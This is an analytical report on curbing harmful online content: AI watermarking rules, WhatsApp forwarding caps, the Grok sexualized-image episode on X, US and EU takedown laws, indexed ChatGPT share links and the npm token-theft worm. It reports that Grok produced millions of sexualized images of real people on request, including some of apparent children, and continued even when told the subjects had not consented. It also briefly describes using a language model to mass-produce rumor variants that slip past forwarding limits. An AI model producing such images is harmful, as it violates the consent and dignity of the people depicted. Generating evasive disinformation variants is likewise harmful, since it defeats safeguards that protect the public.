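A stronger argument is that the law sets the same minimum for every company, so none loses customers by marking its text while its rivals don't. Both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced marks once the law required them. Indicator also found companies that publicly committed to watermarking only after the EU and Californian rules had taken effect. This is good evidence that legislation changes what companies do. However, OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU, which suggests that some companies comply narrowly.

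The Code could also fix some of the labelling failures of March 2026, when platforms missed marks because generators wrote them in different formats. At the time, Meta put its AI marker in ordinary, unsigned metadata, which doesn't meet the Code's requirement for a digital signature. If Meta and the other signatories all adopt the same signed standard, LinkedIn and Pinterest will need to read only one format.

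The marks are fragile, and the people most likely to deceive can avoid them. There is still a case for marking ordinary AI content, because most of it comes from people with no reason to hide anything. The law firm Slaughter and May doubts that transparency will hold up as content moves between platforms, which is a reasonable worry because platforms have no duty to preserve the marks.

The Code and the European Commission have partly answered the privacy objection. Logging everything a chatbot writes would be a serious risk, but the Code made logging optional. The Commission rules out processing information about a content's creator in order to mark the content. Detectors remain a concern, because a journalist who wants to check a leaked photo may have to upload it to the company whose software made it. Signatories must delete such uploads immediately after the check, but the journalist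 has to trust them to do so. Detection software that runs on the journalist's own computer would avoid this problem. The Commission calls this the ideal, but the Code also accepts an online service.

Marking AI content at the source can do little to slow the spread of fakes unless platforms act on the marks. In the earlier example, 70% of marks survive, platforms label 60% of the surviving ones, and a label cuts reposts by 7%. Suppose the law raises the share of fakes that start out with a mark from 50% to 90%. The overall fall in reposts then grows from 1.5% to 2.6%. If platforms also had to label every mark that survives, it would reach 4.4%. In this example, a duty on platforms would add more than the marking duty, but the EU has so far only encouraged platforms to label marked content.

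## WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

Limits on forwarding can slow the spread of a fake even if it has no mark or label. Since 2018, WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app with more than two billion users, has capped how many chats a person can forward a message to at once. The caps apply to every message, whether a person or an AI system made it, and the first ones came years before AI-generated images were common. They are evidence about rate limits in general, not about AI content specifically.

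### Four limits in four years

False rumors about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India in 2018, and mobs killed more than two dozen people. According to *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, the lynchings led WhatsApp to set its first forwarding limit, 20 chats at once. WhatsApp set a stricter limit of five in India, which Meyer (2018) called its biggest market.

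| Date | New limit | Change that WhatsApp reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20 chats at once, 5 in India | No separate figure |
| January 2019 | 5 chats at once everywhere | Over 25% fewer forwarded messages |
| April 2020 | 1 chat at once for messages with at least five forwards behind them | Over 70% fewer such messages |
| May 2022 | 1 group at once for any message that someone has already forwarded | About 20% fewer forwarded messages to groups |

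For six months, Indians had a limit of five while everyone else had 20. This allowed a comparison of the two limits, but WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), as updated in January 2019, reports only that the limit "significantly reduced forwarded messages around the world".

In 2024, Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, urged WhatsApp to add a pause before forwarding during elections. WhatsApp refused, partly on the grounds that separate rules for some users would be technically difficult. It had already run a separate rule for India, which weakens that argument. Its stronger objections were that a national rule would miss voters living abroad and that making forwarding any harder would mostly delay harmless messages.

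### How the app counts forwards

WhatsApp can't read the messages it carries, because the sender's phone encrypts them and only the recipients' phones can decrypt them. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks the app's features, explains that each message contains a hidden counter that goes up by one with each forward. When the counter reaches five, the recipient's app shows a double arrow and allows forwarding to only one chat at a time. The counter doesn't record who wrote the message or who passed it on.

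One copy can't update the counter in another, so each counter shows only how many forwards separate that copy from the original. A joke that six friends pass along one by one gets the double arrow after five forwards, but a rumor that one person forwards to 1,000 chats, five at a time, has a count of one in every chat.

The count also restarts if someone saves a picture and sends it as a new message. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported that fact-checkers in Brazil were already seeing people do this in July 2018.

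### What fell by 70%

WhatsApp first gave the 70% figure in late April 2020, a few weeks after the one-chat limit began. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reported that the figure was a drop in the number of "highly forwarded" messages, those whose counter had reached five. WhatsApp's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's disinformation code, describes the same drop as a 70% reduction in "virality", a much broader claim.

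Some of the fall follows directly from the limit. If people used to forward such a message to 3.3 chats on average and could now choose only one, the number of forwards would drop by 70% even if just as many people forwarded it. That would still be a real reduction in copies.

However, WhatsApp published no comparison with users who didn't have the limit. In April 2020, it had just seen a "significant increase" in forwarding as the pandemic spread, and some of that increase might have subsided without the limit. If forwarding would otherwise have kept rising, the limit's effect was larger than the figure.

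The count also leaves out copies without the flag. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times, 59% had no flag. Some of these may have been early copies forwarded fewer than five times, but the study found that people could easily get around the limits.

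Suppose 100 flagged copies of a rumor circulated before the limit and 30 afterwards. If 59% of copies lacked the flag afterwards, the total number of copies was then about 73 (30/0.41). WhatsApp's figure is therefore consistent with a real fall of 27%, if every copy had the flag before the limit, or 70%, if 59% already lacked it.

The figure also doesn't show how many people saw the messages, since a chat can be with one friend or a group of hundreds. Mozilla concluded that it couldn't judge whether the limits worked without knowing how WhatsApp measured success.

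### The 2019 simulation

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the earlier limits on a model of real groups. They joined 6,470 public political groups, with about 390,000 users in all, around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They linked groups that shared a member and used image fingerprints to track 784,000 distinct images between groups.

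They adapted their model from epidemiology. A user is "susceptible" before seeing a message, "exposed" after seeing it in a group, and "infected" after sharing it. The simulation starts with one infected user, who sends the message to a limited number of groups. Everyone in those groups becomes exposed and has a fixed chance of sharing the message, and the process repeats. The researchers compared limits of 256, 20 and 5 groups.

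The message could reach the entire network within about 60 rounds, whatever the limit. Lower limits mainly slowed it down. The paper reports a tenfold slowdown in its results section, but its conclusion states that a limit of five can delay a message by up to a factor of 100 compared with a limit of 256.

A forwarding limit could hardly stop a message in the basic model, because the model assumes that users never lose interest. Even if each exposed person has only a 0.1% chance of sharing it, the message eventually reaches everyone. Melo and colleagues therefore also tried messages that expire. With a limit of five and a 10% chance of sharing, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually infected almost all of them. They didn't compare different limits in this version, so it doesn't show when a delay is long enough to stop a message.

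In their data, 80% of the images that appeared in at least two groups were gone within two days, so a tenfold slowdown could keep many of them from spreading far. But the fastest content can still spread widely under the limit. When the researchers used the real gaps between posts in India, where they found a lot of automated, spam-like posting, a message reached 60% of users in 200 minutes with a limit of five.

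### Message logs from after the limits

Later studies all find that the limits don't stop viral messages, but none measures how much the limits slow them. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) is the most detailed. Some 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, India, donated messages from 5,953 groups, mostly private, between October 2023 and June 2024, when all four limits were in force. About 1.5% of the messages had a forwarding count of five or more.

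The researchers saw only a small sample of groups, so they used a model to estimate how many further groups each group passed a message to. The average was about 2.9 for content they had not classified, 3.7 for misinformation and 3.8 for hate speech and propaganda. They assumed that the sample contained 2% of all groups. If it contained 1%, the estimate for misinformation would be 4.2, and if it contained 5%, 3.1. Both are far above 1, the threshold for a chain to grow.

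The method excludes anything that appeared in only one group, so this finding describes messages that had already spread and doesn't mean that the average WhatsApp message grows.

Content with a forward count of zero spread to about as many further groups as content that someone had forwarded once (2.79 against 2.78). The counter therefore seems to miss a lot of material that people carry between groups without using the forward button, though some of this content may be greetings and stock pictures that several people found independently.

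*From Fake News to Real Protests* analyzed 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023, and describes organized campaigns that also continued to abuse WhatsApp despite the forwarding limits. Neither study has data from before the limits, so they can't show how much the limits helped.

### When a cap stops growth and when it delays it

A worked example shows why the same cap can stop one message and only delay another. Count the message in one chat as one copy. Suppose 10 people read each chat, a fixed share of them forward the message, and everyone who forwards it uses the full cap once. Then R, the average number of further copies per copy, is

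R = readers per chat × share who forward × chats per forward

| Share of readers who forward | Cap of 20 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3% | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 15% | 30 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

*R for three hypothetical messages.*

The dull message in the first row dies out under every cap, while the alarming one in the last row keeps growing even under the tightest. For the message in the middle row, a cap of 1 stops growth and a cap of 5 only slows it. If each round of forwarding takes four hours, this message passes 10,000 new copies in a single round after one day with a cap of 20, and after nearly four days with a cap of 5. If people lose interest after two days, the cap of 5 limits it to about 390 chats in total.

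Larger groups weaken a cap. The median group in the data from Liu and colleagues had 104 members. If all of them read the message, even a cap of one stops growth only when fewer than about 1% forward it. WhatsApp has also raised its maximum group size from 256 to 1,024. Forwarding a message once to 20 groups of 256 people reaches at most 5,120 people, the same maximum as forwarding it to five groups of 1,024. The larger groups can therefore cancel out the cut from 20 chats to five. *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* makes a similar complaint and concludes that some of the restrictions were for show.

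The timing of the strictest cap matters too. Under the 2020 rule, a message could go to five chats at a time until its counter reached five. In the example, the alarming message would reach about 27,000 chats before the one-chat cap applied to any copy. The 2022 rule applies after the first forward, so it should work far better against a message that spreads through groups.

Real users rarely forward as much as the example assumes. If everyone had always forwarded to the maximum number of chats, cutting that limit from 20 to 5 would have reduced forwards by 75%, but WhatsApp reported a drop of only a little over 25%. The limits apparently affected mainly a minority of heavy forwarders.

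Those heavy forwarders can also forward the same message repeatedly. The cap applies to each forward, so mass forwarding remained possible but took much more manual effort (MacRumors, 2020). In the middle row, a cap of 1 gives an R of 0.3. If everyone who forwards the message does so four times, to a different chat each time, R rises to 1.2 and the message's reach grows again.

Copying and pasting has a similar effect because it resets the counter. Suppose a share q of the people passing the message on send it as a new message to five chats, while the others forward it to one. R is then 0.3 × (1 + 4q), which exceeds 1 once q is above 58%. If the message's R under the cap were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the threshold would be 25%. So a cap can still work despite some evasion if it brings R well below 1, but not if R is only just below 1.

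### Many versions of one message

WhatsApp's forwarding limits apply to AI-generated pictures just as they do to any other picture. When Mozilla asked about AI content in 2024, the company pointed to these existing limits and to work with fact-checkers, including a helpline for deepfakes in India.

But the counter tracks each message separately, and AI makes it easy to produce many. Someone can have a language model write 1,000 versions of a rumor and send each to a different chat, and the count for every version starts at zero. Even if a cap of 1 applied from the start and held R at 0.3, each version would reach about 1.4 chats on average, or about 1,400 for all of them. The cap would limit how far each version spreads, but the sender could still raise the total by sending more versions. This is an inference from how the counter works, since the WhatsApp studies don't separate AI-written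 variants from other messages.

Fingerprints solve only part of this problem. *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* proposes storing a list of hashes of fact-checked content on each phone, so that the app could add a warning or limit sharing without anyone else reading the message. It could catch a known picture that someone had saved and sent again. But a newly generated picture of the same invented flood would probably not match, so fact-checkers would have to add each version to the list.

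Automation also removes the tedium of repeated forwarding, which the caps rely on to deter people. A limit on each sender fits this problem better because it counts all the versions together, whatever they contain. WhatsApp told Mozilla that it already bans more than 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. If an account could start only 50 new chats a day, someone who wanted to send 1,000 versions in one day, each to a new chat, would need 20 accounts and would have to keep WhatsApp from noticing any of them.

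## Removing outputs after publication: Grok images and shared ChatGPT conversations

WhatsApp's caps slow the forwarding of messages that already exist. A company that runs an image generator can also limit what people make, and a platform can delete what people have posted. X (formerly Twitter) did some of both in January 2026, after users of its chatbot Grok had made millions of sexualized images.

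### Grok's image edits on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. It has an account on X, and on 29 December 2025 it gained a feature for editing photos, including photos of strangers. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and the account posted the results publicly.

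Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to the intelligence company Peryton, as reported in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

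On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, though Quartz, a business news site, reported that non-paying users could still edit images on X. On 14 January, X announced further restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people, Kapoor (2026) reported the next day in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X also promised extra blocks in places where such content is illegal, but didn't say which.

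### How researchers estimated the volume

Two groups made separate estimates of how many of the images were sexualized.

| | *The New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share sexualized | At least 41% | About 65% |
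| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

*The two estimates, as Conger and colleagues describe them.*

The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The Center, a campaign group that studies online hate, counted a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. Some gap between the totals is to be expected given these different methods, and both totals support the claim that Grok's account posted millions of such images.

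The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, or about 0.5%, which extrapolates to roughly 23,000 of some 4.6 million images. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center's definition of a sexualized image includes swimwear and is broader than many legal definitions of child sexual abuse material, the term some later accounts apply to all of these images. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. The totals therefore count sexualized images, an unknown share of which were non-consensual.

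### What the restrictions changed

Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. A week after the January blocks, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The blocks did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that the chatbot still made sexualized pictures of people, even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent. However, Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in such large numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

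This is good evidence that fewer new images appeared publicly on X. It is weaker evidence that the paywall caused the drop, because requests had peaked six days earlier and interest may already have been fading. It also doesn't show that people made fewer images overall, since some may have moved from the public account to the app, where outsiders can't count the images. Even so, an image that stays in a private chat does less harm than one posted under the victim's own photo.

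There is much less evidence about copies already in circulation. On 15 January, 29% of the 101 sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The rest had gone, but the figures don't distinguish removal by X from deletion by users. Even after a post had disappeared, X still served its image to anyone who had the file's direct address. Neither estimate covers copies that people saved or reposted elsewhere.

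Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, including some of celebrities and an elected American politician. xAI runs that website and could have deleted them.

X's own figures don't supply the missing information. In its filings to the EU's database of moderation decisions, X reports that it acts on content with no delay and that 99% of its recent decisions were purely manual. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes this combination as implausible, which seems right, since people need time to review an image. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X's three annual risk reports under the Act don't mention Grok. The European Commission's investigation of the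 affair was still open in early December 2026.

Better data may come from Canada, where the Privacy Commissioner concluded on 11 June that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that both companies promised quarterly reports and yearly outside audits. The Commissioner reserved judgment on whether these would work.

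### Notices, human review and fingerprints

Removal usually starts when someone reports a post, and a moderator or a program then decides whether it breaks the rules. Intimate images are hard to judge because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. X allows consensual nudity, so a moderator reviewing a nude photo has to determine consent from other information.

Fingerprint matching spares the victim from having to report every new copy. StopNCII, a free service for adults, does this without ever receiving the picture:

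1. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device computes a fingerprint and sends only the fingerprint to StopNCII. Nobody can view the picture from it.
3. StopNCII passes the fingerprint to the platforms that take part.
4. Each platform computes fingerprints of images on its own service, compares them with the list, and can remove or block a match.

A victim needs a copy of the image to fingerprint it, so someone who has only heard that a fake exists can't do this. Each new fake made from the same photo also needs its own fingerprint, and Grok users could make each fake with a single sentence. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls fingerprint matching only a partial solution, because edited versions can get past it.

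Partial matching can still stop some chains of copying. Suppose half of all re-uploads go to participating platforms, and matching catches 61% of those, the rate at which one open fingerprint identified altered images in the October benchmark. Matching then blocks about 30% of all re-uploads. If each copy would otherwise lead to 1.2 more, it now leads to about 0.83, and the chain dies out. If each copy would otherwise lead to three more, it still leads to about 2.1, and the number of copies keeps growing. Increasing the share of re-uploads that participating platforms receive would help as much as increasing the match rate by the same proportion, because the share blocked is the product of the two.

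### The 2024 audit of X

Qiwei and colleagues tested whether the legal basis of a complaint affects how a platform responds. They generated nude pictures of five invented women and used face recognition and reverse image search to check that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture from ten new X accounts, making 50 posts in all. They reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules forbid, and the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that obliges platforms to remove infringing material promptly.

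| | Copyright notice | Report of non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5 (temporarily) | 0 of 5 |

X removed each woman's copyright-reported images within minutes of each other, so it probably handled them as a single case. That makes the test closer to a comparison of five cases with five than of 25 with 25. Even then, chance alone would produce such a complete split less than 1% of the time. The copyright notices were also longer and more detailed than the other reports, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short notice. This difference might explain some delay on the other reports, but it is unlikely to explain three weeks without any removals.

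Copyright is still a poor tool for victims. It normally belongs to whoever took the photo, so it covers a selfie but not a picture that an ex-partner took. X also forwards the complaint, including the complainant's full name and street address, to the person who posted the image. And X was unusually fast. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of copyright notices, found that web hosts removed only 4% of the reported URLs within 48 hours. The sites that victims reported most often were small.

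While preparing the audit, the researchers also found that reporting one copy on X left identical copies online, even when the same account had posted them.

No newer test of this kind seems to exist. X has since added an option for reporting content under a US law that took full effect in May 2026, so repeating the audit would show whether a legal duty has improved X's handling of nudity reports, as it did for copyright reports.

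### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both real and AI-generated intimate images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies, though Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. The word "identical" may matter more, because a platform that compares only ordinary hashes would miss a resized copy and could argue that the law doesn't cover it.

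The 48 hours run from the request, not from publication, and Qiwei and colleagues cite research in which online content peaks within 30 hours. A platform that meets the deadline may therefore still remove the picture after most viewers have seen it. The rule limits persistence much more than spread, since without it an image could stay up for years.

In May, the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the duty and opened a website for complaints. Platforms risk penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The agency also warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. On 23 September, the FTC was still inviting complaints about missed deadlines in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have brought a case against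 a platform by early December.

Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, all except Apple had some way to report a deepfake nude, though several were hard to find and Bluesky's required an account. A form is necessary for removal but does not guarantee it, and Indicator did not check how many requests platforms receive, how many images they remove, or how fast.

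*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, published in February 2026, reported that deepfake pornography had so far withstood both regulation and action by platforms. The 48-hour duty had not yet begun.

### Wrongful removal

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act's short deadline, large fines and legal protection for mistaken removals encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false complaints against trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech. President Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X.

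Suppose a platform thinks that only 5% of a certain kind of removal request are valid, and that the FTC would fine it for one in 100 failures to act on a valid request. Ignoring a request of that kind would cost it an average of about $27 in fines (0.05 × 0.01 × $53,088). A proper review could easily cost more than that in staff time. Removing the picture carries no fine, and the platform is protected even if the picture turns out to be lawful, so the cheapest policy is to remove every picture that someone reports.

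Supporters reply that victims previously had no federal right to removal, and that relying on platforms' goodwill had failed them. The audit of X supports this, since the type of complaint backed by a law got images removed within a day and the other type got none removed. Wrongly removing a lawful picture is also easier to correct than leaving up a fake nude, because a platform can restore the picture but can't recall copies that people have already saved. That argument is strong for private individuals but weaker for a news photo in the week before an election, when a false complainant may only want it offline for a few days.

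The two concerns are partly compatible. US copyright law lets the person who posted something contest its removal, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act could have included a similar procedure and kept the 48-hour deadline. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to include these removals in their transparency reports. The worry about wrongful removal is well founded, but its frequency has not yet been measured. Counts of requests, refusals and reversals would show how often it happens.

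### The EU's ban on the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

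A provider can break the ban without building a nudify app. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes text that also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". That could apply to a general chatbot like Grok. However, many of the January pictures may fall outside the ban because they showed people in bikinis or underwear, and the wording concerns intimate parts and explicit acts.

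*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudify sites were still reachable from at least two EU countries on the first day of the ban. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz had uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten most popular sites. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026). The only safeguard Mantzarlis and Shultz found was a box users ticked to confirm consent.

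The test used an invented woman, so it doesn't prove that each site would undress a real one, though a tick box is unlikely to stop anybody. It also took place before authorities had time to act. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the European Commission has meanwhile demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. This may work better than pursuing each site, because apps depend on app stores and advertising to find customers.

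If the ban works, there will be fewer new images. It doesn't require anyone to delete the old ones.

### ChatGPT conversations in search results

Sometimes the people who published an AI output want it removed. When a ChatGPT user shares a conversation, OpenAI creates a web page that anyone with the link can read. OpenAI used to state on its help page that search engines did not index these pages. By 28 April 2025, users could choose to allow indexing, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

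Users sharing a ChatGPT conversation could tick a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller, lighter text explained that the chat could then appear in search results, but many people apparently ticked the box without understanding this. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal. It also found shared Grok conversations in Google's results that August.

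OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". By 2 August 2025 it had withdrawn the option, and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the feature had created too many opportunities for accidental sharing. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, treats the episode as a design problem. That seems fair, since there was a warning and people still misunderstood it.

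OpenAI tagged the pages so that search engines would leave them out, and Google removed those already listed at OpenAI's request. But the Internet Archive, which keeps long-term copies of web pages, already held more than 100,000 shared chats, according to Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025). Growtika, a search marketing company, is the only source for this number. If it is roughly right, the archive held over 20 times as many chats as Google had reportedly listed.

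Some chats may also have ended up in the web text that companies use to train models, though nobody appears to have counted how many. A tag that OpenAI adds later has no effect on copies that others have already collected.

### Deleting the original and reaching the copies

Deleting a shared link removes OpenAI's page, but Windows Central warns that the conversation may stay in search results for a while. Removing the search result makes the page harder to find, but anyone with the address can still open it. Neither step affects the archive, which has its own copy and decides for itself whether to delete it. A user who wants a chat removed therefore has to deal with at least three organizations, and still can't delete copies that strangers have saved.

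X controlled both the account that posted the Grok images and the servers that stored them, so it could have deleted every original, but it left some posts up and kept files available after their posts were gone. OpenAI acted within days on the shared ChatGPT conversations but had no control over the archive. A legal deadline can help when a company is able to delete content but hasn't done so. Removing copies held elsewhere requires cooperation between services, as with StopNCII, and even that reaches only the platforms that take part.

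The safest time to protect a shared conversation is before its page becomes public. Making links private by default, with no option to list them in search, would have prevented most of the exposure with little inconvenience to people who only wanted to show a chat to a friend.

In the archived chats, Growtika found résumés, business plans and personal confessions under real names, as well as API keys, a kind of credential. Unlike the other content, the keys can be made useless without finding the archived copies. When the owner cancels a key, every copy stops working at once.

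## The npm worm and the move to short-lived tokens

People can cancel a leaked key only once they know about the leak, but a key with an expiry date eventually stops working even if nobody notices. After a worm spread through the code registry npm in autumn 2025, npm's owner, GitHub, shortened the life of the tokens people use there. More worms followed in 2026, so npm offers unusually good evidence of which thefts expiry can contain.

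### A worm in shared code

People who build websites and apps usually download some of their code as ready-made packages, for jobs such as drawing a chart or formatting a date. One package often needs many others. Packages for the programming language JavaScript mostly come from npm, which GitHub calls the largest package repository in the world. GitHub says people publish more than 30,000 packages there each day.

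The maintainer of a package can release a new version by logging in to npm, or can give a program a publishing token to do it automatically. Anyone who steals that token can publish in the maintainer's name.

The worm, known as Shai-Hulud, spread using stolen npm tokens. When a developer installed an infected package, malware searched the developer's computer for tokens. If it found one for npm, it used the token to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which other developers then installed. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the worm kept spreading without further action by the attackers.

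GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September 2025. It says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the malware. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages with over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure probably counts versions. According to ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025), the attackers collected stolen data through a web service whose free plan allowed only 100 requests, and the service soon cut them off. The stolen secrets were still visible in GitHub's logs.

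A new version of the worm appeared on 24 November. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) puts the first infection at 03:16 GMT. The worm reached packages from the analytics company PostHog about 55 minutes later, and packages from Postman, which makes tools for software developers, roughly an hour after that. PostHog's infected packages were available until 09:30, according to ilert, an incident-management company. Chehab reports in *Root Cause Analysis* that Postman's 17 infected packages were available for about six hours.

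Both companies took the infected versions down, and PostHog revoked its publishing tokens. About a week after the outbreak, the cloud security company Wiz reported in *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* that the worm was still spreading, but much more slowly.

### Lifetime, renewal, revocation and key binding

A token's lifetime is the time from when it is issued until it expires. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, compares a key that lasts 90 days with a token that lasts 15 minutes. A thief could misuse the key for up to 8,640 times as long as the token. The shorter lifetime doesn't reduce the harm by the same factor, because a thief who needs only one minute can do the same damage with either.

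Renewal lets a program keep working when a task outlasts its token. In OAuth, the program often renews with a second credential, called a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who steals the refresh token can do the same, so the short lifetime of each access token no longer protects the owner. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) recommends five-minute tokens for AI agents, with a maximum number of renewals and no way to gain permissions by renewing. The article promotes Artis's own design, but a cap on renewals is a sensible response to refresh token theft.

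Revocation can end a token before it expires, but someone has to notice the theft, and every service that accepts the token has to receive the cancellation. Artis's design is meant to deliver it to all of them within 30 seconds. GitGuardian notes that many systems are slower or enforce revocation inconsistently, in which case the token often expires before revocation stops the misuse.

Unlike a bearer token, a key-bound token works only with a secret key that the legitimate holder keeps, so a stolen token is useless on its own. The holder's software signs a message with the key, and the service checks the signature before accepting the token. This is very effective if a token leaks through a log file or a chat, but much less so if malware is running on the holder's own computer, because the malware may be able to use the key too.

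### Twelve days of access through Salesloft Drift

A theft in August 2025 shows how much can depend on revoking tokens. Businesses used Drift, an AI chat product sold by Salesloft, to talk to visitors on their websites. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have prevented the theft if the thieves could also renew them. A chat product that has to stay connected day and night needs a credential to renew its access, and the company has to protect that credential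 particularly well.

Revoking the tokens ended access through Drift, but the thieves kept the data they had copied. Google found that they had searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Each affected company then had to find and replace those credentials itself.

### GitHub's new rules for npm

In September 2025, GitHub announced that npm publishing tokens would last seven days. Under the looser rule it introduced in October, new tokens last seven days by default, but maintainers can choose up to 90, according to Speakeasy, a developer-tools company. In November, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) extended the 90-day cap to existing publishing tokens, so any set to expire after 3 February 2026 would stop working on that date.

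GitHub also retired "classic" tokens, an older, long-lived type that maintainers often reused. It first gave maintainers until 19 November to replace them, but the tokens kept working until 9 December, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). The second worm struck between those dates. If GitHub had kept to the November deadline, any classic tokens the worm stole would already have been useless.

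GitHub's preferred replacement is trusted publishing, in which a release system gets a credential for one job:

1. The maintainer tells npm which project's release process may publish a package.
2. When that process runs, the system running it issues a signed statement that identifies the process.
3. npm checks the statement and issues a temporary publishing credential.
4. The process publishes the package, and the credential soon expires.

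The maintainer no longer has to store a publishing token, so a thief who searches the project's files or settings won't find one. But an attacker who gets malicious code into the release process can use the short-lived credential before it expires.

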